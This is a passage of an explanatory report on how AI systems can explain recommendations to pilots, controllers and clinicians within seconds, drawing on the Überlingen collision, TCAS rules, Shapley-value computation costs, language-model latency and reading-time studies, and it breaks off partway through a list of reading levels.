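# Explaining AI recommendations to operators under hard time pressure

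## The operator's task and the time available

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly advise *operators*, trained people who must act on live and sometimes dangerous situations. Operators include pilots, air traffic controllers, emergency physicians and control-room staff in power plants. A *recommendation* is an action or judgement that an AI system proposes and that the operator may accept or reject, such as an airport to divert to or a warning that a patient needs blood. An *explanation* is information on the display about why the system made that recommendation. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research on AI advice has given people as much time as they liked. An operator may have half a minute, and must spend most of it on tasks other than reading.

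The collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002 is an example of such a decision. A Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and commands a climb or a descent when a collision threatens. The appendices to the German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) list events by the number of seconds before impact. At 50 seconds, TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits. At 43 seconds, the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev crew to descend, and at 38 seconds they began to. At 36 seconds, TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. "It says 'climb'," said a copilot in the Tupolev. "He is guiding us down," a colleague answered.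 The Tupolev crew kept descending, the Boeing crew followed their TCAS command to descend, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. According to a simulation that Switzerland cites in the appendices, the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands accurately.

TCAS runs on fixed logic and is not an AI system in today's sense, but the Tupolev crew faced the problem an AI recommendation poses. They had two conflicting pieces of advice and about half a minute to choose. The controller's instruction came with a short reason ("I have crossing traffic"), while the TCAS command came with none. This does not show that the reason decided their choice, because the instruction also came first, and from a person with authority over the flight.

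*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. These three levels come from a model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) uses the model in a study of how pilots choose a diversion airport. The Tupolev crew knew what was happening. They had been discussing the other aircraft's symbol on their display for more than a minute before the first alert, and the commander had seen the aircraft itself from about ten nautical miles away. Their difficulty was in predicting what would happen next. TCAS units coordinate their commands, so that when one aircraft is told to climb, the other is told to descend, and the BFU found that the crew's decision did not take this into account.

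*Workload* is the share of an operator's mental capacity that the current tasks take up. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the command came, because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He flew the manoeuvre promptly, but the crew took 23 seconds to tell the controller, partly because the radio frequency was busy. *Over-reliance* is following a recommendation that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. If the controller's instruction counts as a recommendation, the Tupolev crew over-relied on it and under-relied on the command from their own collision-avoidance system.

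### How long operators have

The *time budget* is the number of seconds between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when action still works. It is usually shorter than the warning time quoted for an alarm, because the action needs time to take effect.

Air traffic controllers, for example, have a short-term conflict alert, which compares radar tracks and warns when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. The article *Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA)* in the aviation-safety library SKYbrary gives the usual look-ahead as two minutes, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, also describes warnings of up to two minutes. On the night of the Überlingen accident, the visual version of this alert was unavailable because of work on the radar system. The BFU estimates that it would have appeared about two and a half minutes before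 the collision. To keep the prescribed distance between the aircraft, the controller had to order the descent at least 103 seconds before the collision, since an aircraft descending at the usual rate needs a minute to lose a thousand feet. The controller would then have had about 47 seconds to see the alert, understand it, choose an instruction and speak it, or longer if the only aim had been to avoid the collision.

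Pilots have less time. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, states that TCAS typically issues its command 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, depending on altitude. Pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds of the command.

Emergency medicine has no such countdown. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested AI support for two decisions in trauma resuscitation, the first treatment of a badly injured patient in the emergency department. The decisions were whether a child needs a blood transfusion and whether the child needs neurosurgery. Severe blood loss and brain injury are two of the most common causes of preventable death in these cases. The time available depends on how fast the patient is bleeding or the pressure in the skull is rising, which the team may not know. Information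 also arrives piecemeal, so it is uncertain when a recommendation becomes worth making.

A flight diversion allows more time, though the limit can pass unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues showed pilots a mock-up in which a passenger has a heart attack and the candidate airports are 20 to 40 minutes' flying time away. Fuel often sets the limit. In their account of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378, the landing gear failed to retract fully after take-off from Crete, and the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. Although the captain had plenty of time to think by cockpit standards, he passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, where the aircraft came down short of the runway with its tanks empty. The pilots in the study try to secure more time in advance by loading extra fuel when the forecast is poor and keeping an alternative airport ready throughout the flight.

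Operators usually have minutes or longer to respond to an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. Automatic protection can shut the reactor down without waiting for their decision, and they then work through written procedures while attending to many alarms. They have more time to read than pilots do, but reading an explanation still takes their attention away from the instruments.

### A command with no reason attached

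TCAS is the limiting case in this report because its designers made no provision for an explanation at the moment of decision. ACAS, the name in EUROCONTROL's title, is the general term for such equipment. TCAS is also ordinary equipment. A rule in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires it on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers.

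TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow or amber. EUROCONTROL says pilots should then look for the other aircraft and prepare for a command, but must not manoeuvre. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which despite its name is a command. The symbol turns into a red square, a voice gives the manoeuvre, and the instruments show which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. If TCAS reverses or strengthens a command, pilots have two and a half seconds to respond. Pilots must obey resolution advisories even if a controller has told them the opposite, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence.

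The traffic advisory is the closest thing to an explanation that TCAS provides, and it comes before the command. When the command arrives, an attentive crew already knows that there is another aircraft and roughly where it is.

EUROCONTROL argues that pilots should obey the command partly because time is short, but also because they lack the knowledge to judge it. The aircraft they see through the window may not be the one that triggered the command, and the other crew may be about to manoeuvre on a command of their own. In over two-thirds of cases in Europe, the aircraft are still as far apart as the rules require when the command comes, so it will often look unnecessary. A pilot who stopped to check would then find seemingly good reasons to ignore it. On this argument, an explanation could do harm even if it took no time to read, because it would encourage pilots to make a judgement they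 cannot make well.

Requiring pilots to obey collision-avoidance commands has not worked perfectly either. ICAO's *RSA11 TCAS*, a safety advisory from the United Nations aviation agency, cites a 2022 EUROCONTROL estimate that pilots fly 40 to 50 per cent of these commands wrongly. As ICAO quotes it, the figure does not separate refusals from late or clumsy manoeuvres, so it is weak evidence about whether pilots trust the commands. ICAO also relays a recommendation that Airbus operators make the most of a mode in which the autopilot helps fly the manoeuvre, which addresses the time pressure by leaving the pilot less to do.

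Pilots who must obey a command without being given a reason need to have learned the reason beforehand. The Tupolev crew had not had a fair chance to learn it. They had never practised TCAS commands in a simulator, and their aircraft manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU counted the contradictory rules and manuals of the time among the causes of the accident.

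The arrangement may not carry over far to AI advice in general. TCAS solves one narrow problem of geometry and coordinates both aircraft, so its designers can defend a rule that pilots always obey it. The pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed listed many more considerations for choosing a diversion airport, including weather, fuel, runway length, parking space, politics, and whether the fire brigade could lay a foam carpet. One of them doubted that any system could cover everything. An operator who knows that the system may have missed something needs a way to tell when it has.

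### What time pressure does to judgement

Time pressure also affects how well an operator can take in information. Summarising earlier research, Swaroop and colleagues report that the stress of time pressure narrows perception: people become less vigilant, hold less in working memory (what a person can keep in mind at once), and use less of the information in front of them. A display that an operator reads easily in training may therefore be too much in an emergency, even with the same number of seconds to read it.

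People also switch to relying on rules of thumb and on recognising situations they have met before, which is quicker than comparing options one by one. Mastrianni and colleagues note that emergency clinicians often decide this way, and that researchers have catalogued thirty ways these shortcuts fail in emergency medicine. One is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a diagnosis but not for evidence against it.

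Two schools of research disagree about whether this is a defect. Heuristics and biases research examines the systematic errors of intuition, mostly in controlled experiments. Naturalistic decision making research observes experts at work to learn how they decide well so quickly. In its best-known model, the recognition-primed decision, an expert thinks of one option that suits the situation, imagines carrying it out, and looks for another only if the first has a flaw. The eight professional pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who averaged more than 10,000 flying hours, fit this model. When time is short, they mostly check only whether the first available option is feasible. They did not consider this ideal, and one said that with less time he had fewer options and made worse decisions.

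If operators decide by recognition, the form of an explanation should matter as well as its length. A hurried pilot is considering one option rather than comparing several, so a statement such as "the runway at your first choice is too short for this landing weight" should help more than a list of numerical weights for a dozen inputs. This is an inference from how experts decide, not a measured result.

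Time pressure also strengthens *anchoring*, in which the first piece of information a person meets pulls their final judgement towards it. Adjusting away from this anchor takes effort, and people stop adjusting sooner when time is short. Swaroop and colleagues believe that an AI recommendation acts as an anchor, so a wrong one does more damage under time pressure. The anchor's place in the order may matter more than its source. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two earlier experiments on volunteers without expertise in the task, and in both, people with less time stayed closer to whatever came first. In one experiment, people saw an AI prediction first, and with more time they moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, they made their own choice first, and with more time they became more willing to give it up for the AI's recommendation.

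The Überlingen crew's behaviour is consistent with anchoring. The controller's instruction reached them seven seconds before the TCAS command, and they had already started to descend when the command came. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. But we cannot tell from one accident whether the crew acted as they did because of anchoring, deference to the controller or the muddled manuals, and professionals may behave differently from the volunteers in the experiments.

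### The time budget as a sum

The seconds that an operator can spend on reading are whatever the other steps leave over:

time budget = noticing + waiting + reading + checking + acting

Noticing is the time until the operator's attention reaches the problem. Waiting is the *explanation latency*, the delay between a recommendation being ready and its explanation appearing on the display. Reading means taking in the words or picture. Checking means comparing the explanation with an independent source, such as an instrument, the view outside or a colleague's opinion. Acting means making the control inputs or giving the spoken instruction.

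Take an invented case with a budget of 30 seconds. The operator spends 3 on noticing, 2 on waiting, 10 on checking and 8 on acting, which makes 23. Seven seconds remain for reading. At four words a second, that is 28 words. An invented message for a case like Überlingen shows how much fits:

> Climb. Traffic at your level is 7 miles away and closing. It has a command to descend. The predicted gap is 600 feet if you climb and under 100 feet if you descend.

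That is 28 words, and it includes the fact the Tupolev crew didn't take into account. It has no room for how certain the prediction is or where the figures come from.

The time left for reading is sensitive to the other terms. Each extra second of latency leaves time for four fewer words, and if checking takes 17 seconds instead of 10, no reading time is left. The steps also affect one another. An explanation that points to the one instrument to check might cut checking from 10 seconds to 6. In the example, the explanation takes nine seconds, two of waiting and seven of reading, so it has to save nine seconds elsewhere or improve the decision enough to justify the time.

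Real operators overlap the steps, so the sum of the step times somewhat overstates the time they need. The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot and began to descend about two seconds after the command, and in a crew of two, one can fly while the other reads. But the sum assumes that the operator knows how much time is available, which a trauma team, for example, generally does not.

With TCAS, a pilot has almost no time for an explanation. If the pilot needs two of the five seconds to react, the remaining three are long enough to take in at most twelve words, but not to check whether they are true.

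### Three purposes, three amounts of time

How serious this limit is depends on what the explanation is for. The most demanding purpose is helping the operator decide whether to accept the recommendation. The operator then needs enough time for both reading and checking, and the explanation has to help show whether this particular recommendation is right. Professionals may not want to do this work while making the decision. The pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues would not have trusted a system blindly, but they rejected the idea of deliberately weighing up their trust in it at that moment.

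An explanation can also help the operator understand the situation, and much of this can happen before the system recommends anything. One of the two mock-ups that Zhang and colleagues showed the pilots worked this way. It ran throughout the flight and marked important facts about nearby airports, such as an approaching storm. Pilots could click on a mark to see the reason for it. Operators can read such explanations in quiet minutes rather than in the seconds after an alarm, but the explanations do not help if the emergency has a cause that nobody was watching for.

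The last purpose is review after the event, for training, investigation or correcting the system, when the operator's time budget no longer applies. EUROCONTROL holds that nobody can tell during an encounter, or shortly afterwards, whether a TCAS command was needed, and that only later analysis of the data can settle it reliably. The BFU published its account of the Überlingen collision 22 months afterwards. But a review needs a record made at the time. The Überlingen impact destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, and investigators recovered the essential data for both aircraft from the one on the Tupolev.

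## How long an explanation takes to produce

The hypothetical time budget in the previous section allowed two seconds to wait for an explanation. Some explanations take well under that, while others take minutes.

Producing an explanation for an operator takes four stages. The model produces its output, an algorithm works out which inputs led to that output, software turns the result into words or a picture, and the display shows it. Explanation latency covers everything after the first stage. *AIRHILT* (2025) describes a simulator for testing AI warnings of aircraft conflicts and a way to time a similar series of steps. Each component logs its start and finish against one shared clock, so researchers can tell whether speech recognition, the decision or the spoken output made a warning late. The time to the first warning is measured from the start of the conflict rather than from when the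 software is ready.

The model often produces its recommendation quickly. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) reports 0.6 to 8.3 milliseconds per decision for several trained systems on a computer with a powerful graphics card. Displaying the result on a screen that redraws 60 times a second adds at most 17 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from running the explanation algorithm or, if a language model writes the explanation, from generating the text.

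### Shapley values and their cost

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. One widely used kind relies on Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

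Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the group S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with typical values. The second bracket is how much the output changes when input i joins the group. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

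Suppose a model estimates the risk of a collision from distance and closing speed. It gives 10 per cent with neither input, 30 per cent with distance alone, 20 per cent with speed alone and 80 per cent with both. Distance adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 40. Speed adds 10 or 50, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the 70-point rise from 10 to 80 per cent.

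With two inputs, this took four runs of the model, because each input can be present or absent. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the software has to run them all unless the model's structure offers a shortcut. Thirty inputs give 1,073,741,824 combinations. At 5 milliseconds each, one explanation would take 62 days, and a thirty-first input would double that. Running every combination is impractical for images. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, estimates that computing one exact value for its example picture would take 300 years or more.

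In practice, software estimates Shapley values from a random sample of input combinations. The error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports that KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match the accuracy of the paper's own faster method on three datasets with 12 to 96 inputs.

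At 5 milliseconds each, 2,000 runs take 10 seconds one after another, which is more than the nine seconds the hypothetical budget left for both waiting and reading. But the runs do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do many at once. If it handles a batch of 100 in 20 milliseconds, all 2,000 runs take 0.4 seconds. Without such hardware, the designer could stop after 500 runs, which take 2.5 seconds, and accept about twice the error. Better sampling can also reduce the number of runs needed. The best sampling method that Jethani and colleagues tried needed only 200 to 500.

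Measured times vary greatly between models and datasets. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, used KernelSHAP to explain 50 cases from each of 14 datasets. This took an average of 610 seconds per dataset, or about 12 seconds per case, but a few very slow datasets raised the average. A typical dataset took closer to two seconds per case. They excluded datasets with many inputs because KernelSHAP was too slow to run on them.

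### Faster routes and what they give up

For decision trees, an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values without running the model a billion times. A tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the algorithm can follow all the combinations of inputs down the branches together. The work grows with the number and size of the trees rather than doubling with each added input. However, the designer has to use a tree-based model, and Jethani and colleagues note that methods built for one type of model often also determine how missing inputs are filled in.

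Before any emergency, FastSHAP trains a second network to produce all the attributions in one pass. In each training step, a program picks an example case and a random group of inputs. The network outputs an attribution for every input. The program adds up the attributions in the group and compares the total with the change in the model's output when it has only that group. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference, so nobody has to compute the true Shapley values first. Jethani and colleagues trained the network on small photographs, which took more than 11 hours. It then explained 1,000 of them in 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took seven and a half hours.

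The attributions are still estimates, and each new version of the model needs a new explainer. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to simulations of physical systems. For airflow around a cylinder, its attributions had a correlation of 0.95 with a much longer reference calculation, compared with 0.99 for KernelSHAP, but it did better than KernelSHAP on several other problems. Training the explainer reduced total computing only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations. That total matters little to an operator who needs one explanation in two seconds, but a team that updates its model every month has to train a new explainer each time.

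Attributions can pass a check that they add up correctly and still be wrong. *GRAIL* (2026) describes fast explainers for signals such as heart traces, with a final adjustment that forces the attributions to add up exactly. In one design, the network learned nothing and produced only an average until the developers gave it information about position in the signal. The adjustment would have made that useless output add up too.

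Sena and Azevedo built a single network that produces the prediction and its attributions together. It explained the same cases in 0.06 seconds per dataset, and its attributions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in KernelSHAP's. Across a larger set of benchmarks, it predicted as well as a similar network trained without explanations, but somewhat worse than TabPFN v2, the leading model of this type. Its average score was 0.848 against 0.872 for TabPFN v2, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

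Designers can also prepare explanations in advance. A diversion system could work out the case for and against each nearby airport every minute, much as the mock-up by Zhang and colleagues marked important facts throughout the flight. An explanation is then ready when the engine fails, but it may leave out the effects of the failure.

Fixed templates are quicker to build and run. The software fills gaps in a sentence such as "Runway too short: needs ___ metres, has ___", which takes negligible time. The runway sequence assistant described in the next section uses templates. Templates can only contain reasons the designer thought of, and one tied to a sensor reading may display a fact that is true but had no influence on the recommendation.

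The simplest option is a model people can read directly. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) sets out that each input's attribution in such a model is the weight times the input, so thirty inputs need thirty multiplications. But a linear model can't represent the collision example above, where distance alone adds 20 points and speed alone adds 10. It would put the risk at 40 per cent when both are present, instead of 80.

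### Explanations written by language models

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Four tokens make about three English words. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, give a rough rule for how much text fits before a deadline:

n ≤ r × (s − t₀)

Here n is the number of tokens, r is the number written per second, s is the deadline in seconds, and t₀ is the time to the first token. The 28-word message in the previous section is about 37 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes it in under 0.4 seconds, so whether it meets a two-second limit depends almost entirely on how soon it starts.

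A model can start replying quickly if it doesn't reason first. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) measured 0.03 to 0.08 seconds to the first token for three open models on an otherwise idle processor, and writing speeds of 45 to 176 tokens a second. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) reports about 0.2 seconds for a short reply in a task where drones avoid one another. That time rises in proportion to the length of the reply and the number of aircraft. A quick reply may still be poor. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues had nine models write a controller's radio messages, which sounded right but often fell short on content. In one case, a model answered "Roger" when it should have handed the pilot over to another controller.

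Many recent models reason before they answer, writing hundreds or thousands of tokens that the user may never see. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) therefore distinguish the first token from the first visible one, which can come tens of seconds later. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) gives delays for OpenAI's GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort, and Barazandeh and colleagues timed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without reasoning. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives independent measurements of a leading model from November 2026 at its highest setting.

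| Model and setting | Delay in seconds | What the delay covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 0.88 | Complete short answer | Barazandeh and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort | 2.06 | Complete short answer | Barazandeh and colleagues |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.9 | First token | *Feedback Indices* |
| GPT-5, high effort | 22.3 | First token | *Feedback Indices* |
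| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 231.55 | First token of the answer | Artificial Analysis |

The tasks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. But about half of Haiku's answers at low effort would miss the two-second allowance, and a pilot with 30 seconds in total could not use GPT-5 at high effort. A wait of nearly four minutes might be acceptable during a diversion with plenty of fuel.

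The same model can also be much slower on a different or busier server. Gao and colleagues, who all have ties to the company OpenMesh AI, compared 19 services running the same open model and found writing speeds from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to one processor from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2 to 1.4 per cent. A control centre could see such a surge when a storm closes an airport and every controller's system requests explanations at once.

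Deadlines may also remove the most useful answers. In simulated laboratory decisions with a 2.1-second limit, Barazandeh and colleagues found that Haiku's late reasoned answers were worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time, because the model had reasoned longest where its answer improved most on the automatic fallback. The study tested decisions rather than explanations, but if explanations follow the same pattern, the average delay will understate the delay in hard cases, where an operator most needs help. Tests that drop late answers hide this problem. In *SACA* (2025), a study of collision avoidance for self-driving cars, the language model had 4.2 seconds and took 5.3 to 5.7 on average, but the performance results covered only the runs that finished in time.

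One way to avoid the delay is to give the answer first and the justification afterwards. *Post-Reasoning* found that asking for a later justification delayed the answer by only 0.02 to 0.07 seconds. The operator can start acting while the justification appears, though text written after the answer cannot have determined that answer. Another way is for the system to reason before anyone asks. In simulated conversations between doctors and patients, *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) found that reaching the best accuracy took about four seconds of reasoning after each message. It proposes doing some of that reasoning during pauses in the conversation.

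### Explanations that arrive out of date

The situation keeps changing while the system prepares its explanation. Two aircraft with a closing speed of 480 knots come 1.3 nautical miles nearer to each other during a 10-second wait. If the explanation gives the distance as 7 nautical miles, the true distance is 5.7 by the time the pilot sees it. The aircraft would meet about 53 seconds after they were 7 miles apart.

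Designers can keep a number such as a distance from going stale by having the system read it from live data when it displays the explanation. A stale reason is harder to correct, because a different input may now matter most. Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, trained a model on four months of radar data from around Incheon airport in South Korea and used its internal attention scores to show which aircraft most influenced another's path. In their example, one arriving aircraft had no visible influence on another. A minute later, the first aircraft had turned onto a shorter route and moved ahead in the landing order, and its score was high. An explanation from before the turn would have pointed the controller to the wrong aircraft. The system therefore needs to check that the recommendation and its main reason still hold before displaying them. A later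 section covers a similar problem with late recommendations in trauma care.

### What work on air traffic control has measured

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, explain the choices of a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program steers one aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide, around a circular no-fly zone, by turning five degrees left or right or flying straight on. To explain a choice, they calculate how much a small change in each of six inputs would change the program's estimate of the reward for its best action. In their sample flight, the position of the no-fly zone mattered most as the aircraft passed it, and the target mattered most afterwards.

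Mehmeti and colleagues state that air traffic control needs explanations that are both accurate and quick. They did not measure how long their explanations took to produce, and no controllers tested them. The calculation is probably fast, since it needs only one backward pass through a small network. But speed is hardly a problem with six inputs, because they have only 64 combinations. At 5 milliseconds a run, even exact Shapley values would take about a third of a second. A sector with 20 aircraft, each with two position coordinates, an altitude, a speed and a heading, has 100 inputs, which is too many to calculate Shapley values exactly.

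Chai and colleagues suggest that their attention scores could support controllers in real time, but they give no timings either, and they leave open whether the scores match what controllers attend to. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* gives timings only for the decision. The shared clock in *AIRHILT* would make it straightforward to measure how long an explanation takes. The software would need to log one additional timestamp, for when the explanation appears on the controller's screen.

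## How much explanation can be read in seconds

The hypothetical time budget left seven seconds for reading the explanation, enough for 28 words at four words a second, which is a rate for ordinary prose. To use an explanation, the operator must also find the part that applies to the case at hand and work out whether it supports the recommendation, so two explanations of the same length can take very different amounts of time.

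### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) timed people as they used explanations of varying complexity. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 367. Most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions. The explanations were lists of if-then rules, supposedly from a machine learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. The researchers chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A typical rule was that if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, the system recommends dairy or vegetables.

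Participants received three facts about an alien and either predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or judged whether changing one fact would change the result of that check. The researchers varied the length of the explanation, the number of newly defined concepts in it, and how often the same condition appeared. They tested each kind of complexity with both meals and medicines, for a total of six experiments. The table gives their estimates of how much each addition lengthened the time to a correct answer.

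| Addition to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more appearance of the same condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Increasing the number of new concepts from one to five added more than 20 seconds, while increasing the length from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of length was statistically clear in only one of the two settings, and the effects of repeated conditions were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

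In these experiments, a concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. In an aviation version, a designer could define "poor landing conditions" once as rain with a crosswind and then use the label, or write "rain and crosswind" each time. Participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combinations in full, even though labels make the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the separate definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan.

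So one unfamiliar label could use up almost all of the hypothetical seven-second budget. A term that operators learned in training should take much less time to read because they do not have to look up its meaning, though the experiments did not test this. This is a reason to write explanations in the operators' vocabulary and leave out developers' names for a model's inputs.

None of the additions significantly reduced accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no deadline, so participants could stay accurate by taking longer. In their pilot studies, where people had to answer quickly or within a time limit, accuracy was much lower. As time ran out, people guessed rather than leave a question unanswered. An emergency is more like the pilot studies, so the additions that took participants extra seconds in the table would probably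 cause operators to make more mistakes when their time is fixed.

Response time depended on the task as much as on the text. Checking a recommendation took about 4 to 16 seconds longer than predicting it, depending on the experiment. The what-if questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting and led to the most errors. Operators deciding whether to accept a recommendation are doing something like the checking task. Whether the advice would still hold with a different wind or a lower blood pressure is a what-if question, and operators would be slow to answer it from a list of rules.

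### Explanations that people skim

Participants in those experiments could not answer without using the explanation. In practice people can ignore it, and many do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 paid online volunteers who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at a table of data and made a choice, then saw an AI suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right for 11 of the 15. One group saw only the suggestion. The other three groups also saw which data had most influenced it, either as coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

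Participants took a median of 5.9 seconds to make their final choice, and in 44.8 per cent of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. As a test, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of the participants who received that explanation missed the instruction.

This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the test was in the easiest case of the set and the AI's suggestion matched the first choice of everyone who saw it, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on the suggestion when it matched their first choice as when it did not. Final choices made in under two seconds were also correct more often (75.1 per cent) than those that took more than 20 seconds (66.8 per cent), probably because people decide easy cases quickly.

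*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports a similar pattern among health professionals. With an explanation, their median time per case was 38 seconds when they agreed with an AI tool and 84 seconds when they went against it. Without one, the medians were 48 and 61 seconds. The explanation may have sped up agreement and slowed disagreement. However, the slower disagreement could be due to chance, and practice may have sped up agreement, because the cases with explanations came after those without.

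If the pattern holds for operators, they will take longest to read an explanation when they disagree with the recommendation, which is also when the explanation can help most. A time budget based on the average reading time would be too short for those cases.

Even experienced professionals can be slow to read explanations. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports interviews with two clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, as they worked through AI predictions of whether patients needed hospital care. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on each explanation based on Shapley values, the feature attributions described in the previous section. They spent over 30 seconds on the slowest of the three kinds of explanation. These are only two people, and they were thinking aloud with no deadline, which slows reading. Still, 17 seconds is more than twice the hypothetical budget.

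### Four levels for the Alicante tower

The right length depends on the moment, so a designer can offer several lengths through *progressive disclosure*, which means showing a short explanation first and more detail only when the operator asks for it. *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2022) gives the navigation app Waze as an example. When there is an accident ahead, a driver can simply accept the new route, check the accident's location and type, or read comments from other drivers.

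*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. The assistant proposes the order in which aircraft should use the runway. A trained model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and an optimisation program searches for the order that gets the last aircraft on or off the runway soonest. The controller sees this order as numbers on the electronic strips that represent the aircraft. Explanations have four levels, each adding to the one before.

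| Level | What it adds | When controllers use it | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before and during operations | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for a change | During operations | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The steps and data that led to the change | During operations | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes in the session | Afterwards, for review and training | 1 to 5 minutes |

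Controllers will use level 2 most. When they hover over an aircraft's place in the order, they see "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. If the first two aircraft swap places, the text for the new first aircraft also shows how much earlier it will use the runway than the other one. The text for the new second aircraft adds "New #1:" and the first aircraft's call sign. Controllers click on an aircraft's number to get level 3.

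The whole phrase is about ten words long, so at four words a second it takes two or three seconds to read, well within the target. But it explains little about why the order changed. The expected time is an output of the optimisation program, and "New #1" repeats the numbers already on the strips. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a more useful message from the same assistant: "BAW412 approaching too fast". In the example, a departing aircraft was due to take off before BAW412 landed. BAW412 was coming in too fast for that to be safe, so the assistant moved it ahead of the departure.

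The controller can read those four words in a second and know to check BAW412's speed. They also suggest an alternative to the new order, which is to contact the pilot about the speed. The controller can reject the proposal without pressing a button, because the assistant restores the old order when it registers that the departing aircraft has been cleared to go first. A short explanation is more useful when the controller can disagree this quickly.

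The four levels derive from a scheme by McDermott and Folds for military command systems. It has six levels, which Venditti and colleagues summarise with approximate reading times:

- the main claim, 10 seconds
- the main reason, 30 seconds
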